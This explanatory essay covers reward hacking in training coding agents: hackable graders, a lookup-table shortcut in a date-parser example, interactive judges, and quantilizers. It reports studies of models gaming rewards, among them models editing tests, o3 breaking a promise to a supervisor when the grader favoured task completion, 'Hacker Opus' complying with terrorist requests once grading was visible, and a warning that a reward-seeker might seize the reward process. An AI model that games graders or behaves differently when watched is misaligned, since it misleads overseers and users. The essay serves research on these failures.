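The average training reward and the average true reward are both weighted sums of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. For each reward, one direction of change in these frequencies raises the average fastest. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change raises the training reward and lowers the true one, and an agent that can vary its behaviour freely can make that change.

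An example with two outcomes shows when the rewards agree. Suppose the agent either fixes the date parser, with probability p, or leaves the bug untouched. The grader is noisy and passes 90% of fixes and 30% of untouched parsers. The average reward is

0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p.

The agent's expected reward rises whenever it fixes the parser more often, so the grader can't be hacked despite its many errors. The grader would go wrong only if it passed untouched parsers at least as often as fixed ones.

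The next case adds a third outcome, a lookup table that handles only the three visible strings, and assumes that the grader passes every fix and every lookup table but no untouched parser. The table below compares two policies (own arithmetic).

| | Correct fix | Lookup table | Bug untouched | Average reward | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Second policy | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.6 | 0% |

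Switching from the first policy to the second raises the reward but eliminates all the correct fixes. The grader makes fewer kinds of mistake than the noisy one, but the agent can deliberately cause the mistake that grader does make.

The result changes if the set of policies is limited. If the agent must pick one of the three outcomes and always produce it, no switch between outcomes raises the reward while making the parser worse, because a fix and a lookup table both earn 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable pairs can exist when the set of policies is finite. But an unhackable pair can still include a poor reward, and the reward in this example gives the agent no reason to prefer the fix to the lookup table.

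Training doesn't limit an agent in this way, because it adjusts probabilities gradually. Considering only policies with a high training reward doesn't help either, because a policy that submits a lookup table 96% of the time earns 0.96, more than the 0.95 earned by one that fixes the parser 95% of the time. Making the lookup table useless, for instance by testing new dates in every run, solves the problem in the example, at least until the agent finds another shortcut.

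Skalse and colleagues also use a cleaning robot to show which omissions are safe. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen matter equally, and the robot cleans some of them. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. But a reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. As a rule of thumb, a reward can omit things if together they matter no more than the least important thing it includes. Tests rarely meet this standard. If the untested date formats together matter more to users than one tested format, a patch that passes one more test can still make the library worse.

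The theorem's practical meaning is limited because it classes a grader that accepts one obscure hack as hackable, along with one that accepts almost anything. It also doesn't give the probability that training will reach the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and suggest measuring it by how likely training is to encounter the bad cases. Their result therefore rules out a general guarantee for imperfect graders, but doesn't show that strengthening a grader is pointless.

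### Whether any fixed reward can last

*The Verification Horizon* claims that no fixed reward function can stay effective as the agent gets more capable, so the grader has to evolve with it. This is clearly right in one sense, because once every run passes a task, GRPO has no differences between runs to learn from, and the developer needs harder tasks or finer grading.

The claim that hacking will inevitably defeat a fixed reward needs more support. The Qwen Team cites Skalse and colleagues for it, but their theorem shows only that a worse policy with a higher reward exists. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. But a grader doesn't have to decide every case. It can reject any program whose correctness it can't establish, although this produces more false fails. Some tasks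 also have exact graders. If the agent has to sort a particular list, a program can check that the result is in order and contains the same items, so even a more capable agent could get a wrong answer passed only by tampering with the grader.

The main experimental evidence is the training run described earlier, in which the ordinary pass rate could stay high while passes that the monitor classified as clean fell sharply. The run shows one fixed reward becoming less reliable during one model's training, as measured by a monitor that also influenced the comparison run.

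The Qwen Team compared training without a monitor to training with one that it kept updating, so the results don't show that the grader has to keep changing. A third run that kept the first version of the monitor throughout would have separated the benefit of updating the monitor from the benefit of having one. To test the claim about capability, the team would also need to train models of different strengths against the same reward. It lists evolving the evaluator and agent together as future work.

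A developer should expect an imperfect reward to become less reliable during training and should keep measuring whether it has, even if some rewards never fail.

### Better evidence can matter as much as a better model

The Qwen Team's work on web pages shows another way to improve a grader. Its static judge was a language model that received screenshots and source code and scored each page against a checklist averaging about 26 items. Over 671 tasks, two versions of this judge ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual comparisons. Ties may explain some of this disagreement, but a judge that ranks models well can still often misjudge single pages, which matters because training rewards individual attempts.

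A static judge also can't check whether a menu opens or a form rejects a bad entry. When the team trained agents against static judges, the agents learned to write longer and longer style and script code, which raised their scores.

The team's interactive judge works in three stages:

1. A planner reads the task and information about the page, then lists all the actions to try, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
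2. A program performs these actions in a real browser and records screenshots, changes to the page and error messages.
3. A language model scores the recording and source code against the checklist.

Training with this judge led to higher test scores than training with the static ones, without the growth in code length. In a separate test, the team generated four pages per task and fine-tuned a model on those the interactive judge selected. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The team didn't report the same test with a static judge, so it's unclear how much of this gain came from the interaction.

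The interactive judge also has weaknesses. The planner chooses every action in advance, so the judge misses any fault that appears only after an unplanned click. The final judge still reads the source code, so misleading comments could influence it.

The evaluator for whole software projects gives a more direct comparison, because the team changed only the model's instructions. For each of 104 tasks, the evaluator tried to pick which of up to four projects did best on the original tests.

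| What the instructions added | Best project chosen |
|---|---|
| Running tests of individual functions | 57.9% |
| Testing the project as a whole | 63.9% |
| Not repairing the code, relying on its own tests or excusing failures | 62.4% |
| Reading only the code it needed | 67.4% |
| Long lists of prohibited commands and extra procedures | 59.6% |

With the fourth set of instructions, results ranged from 54.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 70.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. Improving the procedure therefore added about as much as a substantial change of model. The exact figures are unreliable, since repeated runs with one evaluator varied by about 10 points either way. The average loss from choosing a worse project also hardly changed between the first and fourth versions. Agreement with the tests on how to rank all the projects is more convincing evidence of improvement, because it rose with each of the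 three revisions.

A weaker model that can run the date parser on new dates may judge it better than a stronger model that only reads the code. Running the code also makes the grader's verdict easier to check, because a person can repeat the run and see whether the date is wrong.

### Agents that aim at the grader

Training may find errors in the grader. A further problem arises if the agent learns to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking and distinguish it from reward hacking. An agent could hack out of habit, for example by skipping difficult tests, without considering its score. A reward-seeker could behave well as long as good behaviour earns the most reward.

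Ordinary tests can't distinguish a well-behaved reward-seeker from an agent that wants to do what the developer intended. The full paper on the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research. It describes a method that changes what the model believes about the grader:

1. Generate thousands of documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite style.
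2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents.
3. Fine-tune another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and measure how often each uses the first style.

The grader gap is

rate when the grader rewards the style − rate when users prefer the style.

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference more than the users'. The two preferences need to conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. Højmark and colleagues used documents to convey the preferences because a model may treat a preference stated in its instructions as a test.

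They applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, all taken before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader increased during training, whether the opposing preference came from users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps between the other parties changed much less.

A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but couldn't complete the task without it. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership had conflicting preferences, with one favouring task completion and the other honesty. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

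| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If a developer had tested only the late model that believed honesty earned the reward, they would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time. It did so largely because of that belief.

Training on hackable tasks had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained two models that learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. On one measure of coding style, the average grader gap rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently got the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to hack more thoroughly.

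The evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from one training run, and the increase was smaller and less consistent on the agentic coding tasks, which most resemble the work discussed here. Fine-tuning on documents may change more than the intended belief. The method also misjudged one of three models trained to please a known party. That model was trained to please users but still slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations, which the researchers attribute mainly to its incomplete training. Repeating the method at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, since the full comparison of coding styles required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

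Højmark and colleagues define a grader to include evaluation graders and monitors. An agent that recognises a check could therefore try to satisfy it even if that check has never affected its reward. They warn that, in the extreme case, a reward-seeker might try to seize control of the reward process.

Anthropic's study of a model trained on hackable environments, mentioned in the previous section, suggests that grading can also bring out bad behaviour. Qi and colleagues published the study in August 2026, and the blog Astral Codex Ten describes it. The researchers trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst environments they could find. It cheated on benchmarks, but did no worse than the regular model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. When the researchers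 told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to comply with such requests.

The blog treats this as potentially good news, because the damage seemed to stay within graded tasks. It gives no rates, so the size of the effect is unclear. The result differs from Anthropic's 2025 finding that models which learned to hack went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. One explanation the blog considers is that the model saw hacking as serving a legitimate purpose, namely passing its training, and so had no reason to see itself as generally bad.

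Even if the optimistic reading is right, the pattern is a problem for a developer testing an agent, because a safety test with no visible grading could have cleared Hacker Opus. The developer can give an agent the same request with and without signs of grading and compare its behaviour. This doesn't require a perfect grader, because an unexplained difference is a warning whichever behaviour is correct. But the comparison fails if the agent recognises both versions as tests.

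### Where a developer can stop checking

In practice, a developer stops when further checks would add little. Several things can justify stopping, but each has a limit.

A simple grader can catch a more capable agent if it has information the agent lacks, such as which dates it will test. The reward reveals some of this information during training. Each pass or fail carries at most one bit, so 64 attempts at a task reveal at most 64 bits about its hidden tests. Specifying 20 random dates from a single century takes about 300 bits, so the agent can't learn them all this way (own arithmetic). But the agent needs very little information to learn that every hidden test has the day-first setting on. Secrecy therefore protects individual answers better than it protects patterns across them.

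As the previous section explained, a check outside the reward stays useful because training doesn't teach the agent to get past it. A reward-seeking agent weakens this protection if it can guess what the check measures. The check could also have been wrong from the start, and keeping it out of training doesn't correct it.

Users find faults in real use that no test covered. The Qwen Team collected about 125,000 records of software engineers at its company using a coding assistant, and training on their reactions raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8%. But 76.6% of the reactions were neutral, and users can react only to faults they notice. If a parser turns 3 April into 4 March, the date still looks plausible, and the error could go unnoticed for weeks. The team also used a language model to interpret the reactions and decide whether each criticism was fair, so the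 model could overrule users whose judgement should have been final. If such reactions determine the reward, the agent may learn to please users instead of helping them.

People have the final say on what the user wanted. If a user needs month-first dates to keep working, a grader's verdict can't change that requirement. But human reviewers can misjudge whether a particular parser meets it. Even if they made no mistakes, finding no hacks in 300 randomly sampled runs would still be consistent with a hack rate of about 1%. Reviewers may also lack the knowledge to judge work beyond their own ability.

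Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers who optimise rewards can prevent hacking only by limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. One option they mention is a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. Keeping the best-scoring tenth of an agent's attempts can raise the share that are hacks at most tenfold. The small model that Wong, Engels and Nanda trained initially tried its loophole in 0.09% of attempts, so one such selection would raise the share to at most 0.9%, whereas ordinary training raised it to 79%.

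The protection disappears if the developer repeats the process, training each new model on the previous selection. The upper limit then rises from 0.9% to 9% after the second round and 90% after the third. The same limit on each round applies to what the agent can learn. If it solves a difficult task honestly in 0.1% of attempts, one round of selection can raise that to at most 1% (own arithmetic). To teach the agent skills that it almost never shows at the start, a developer has to optimise much harder, which gives rare hacks the same opportunity to spread.
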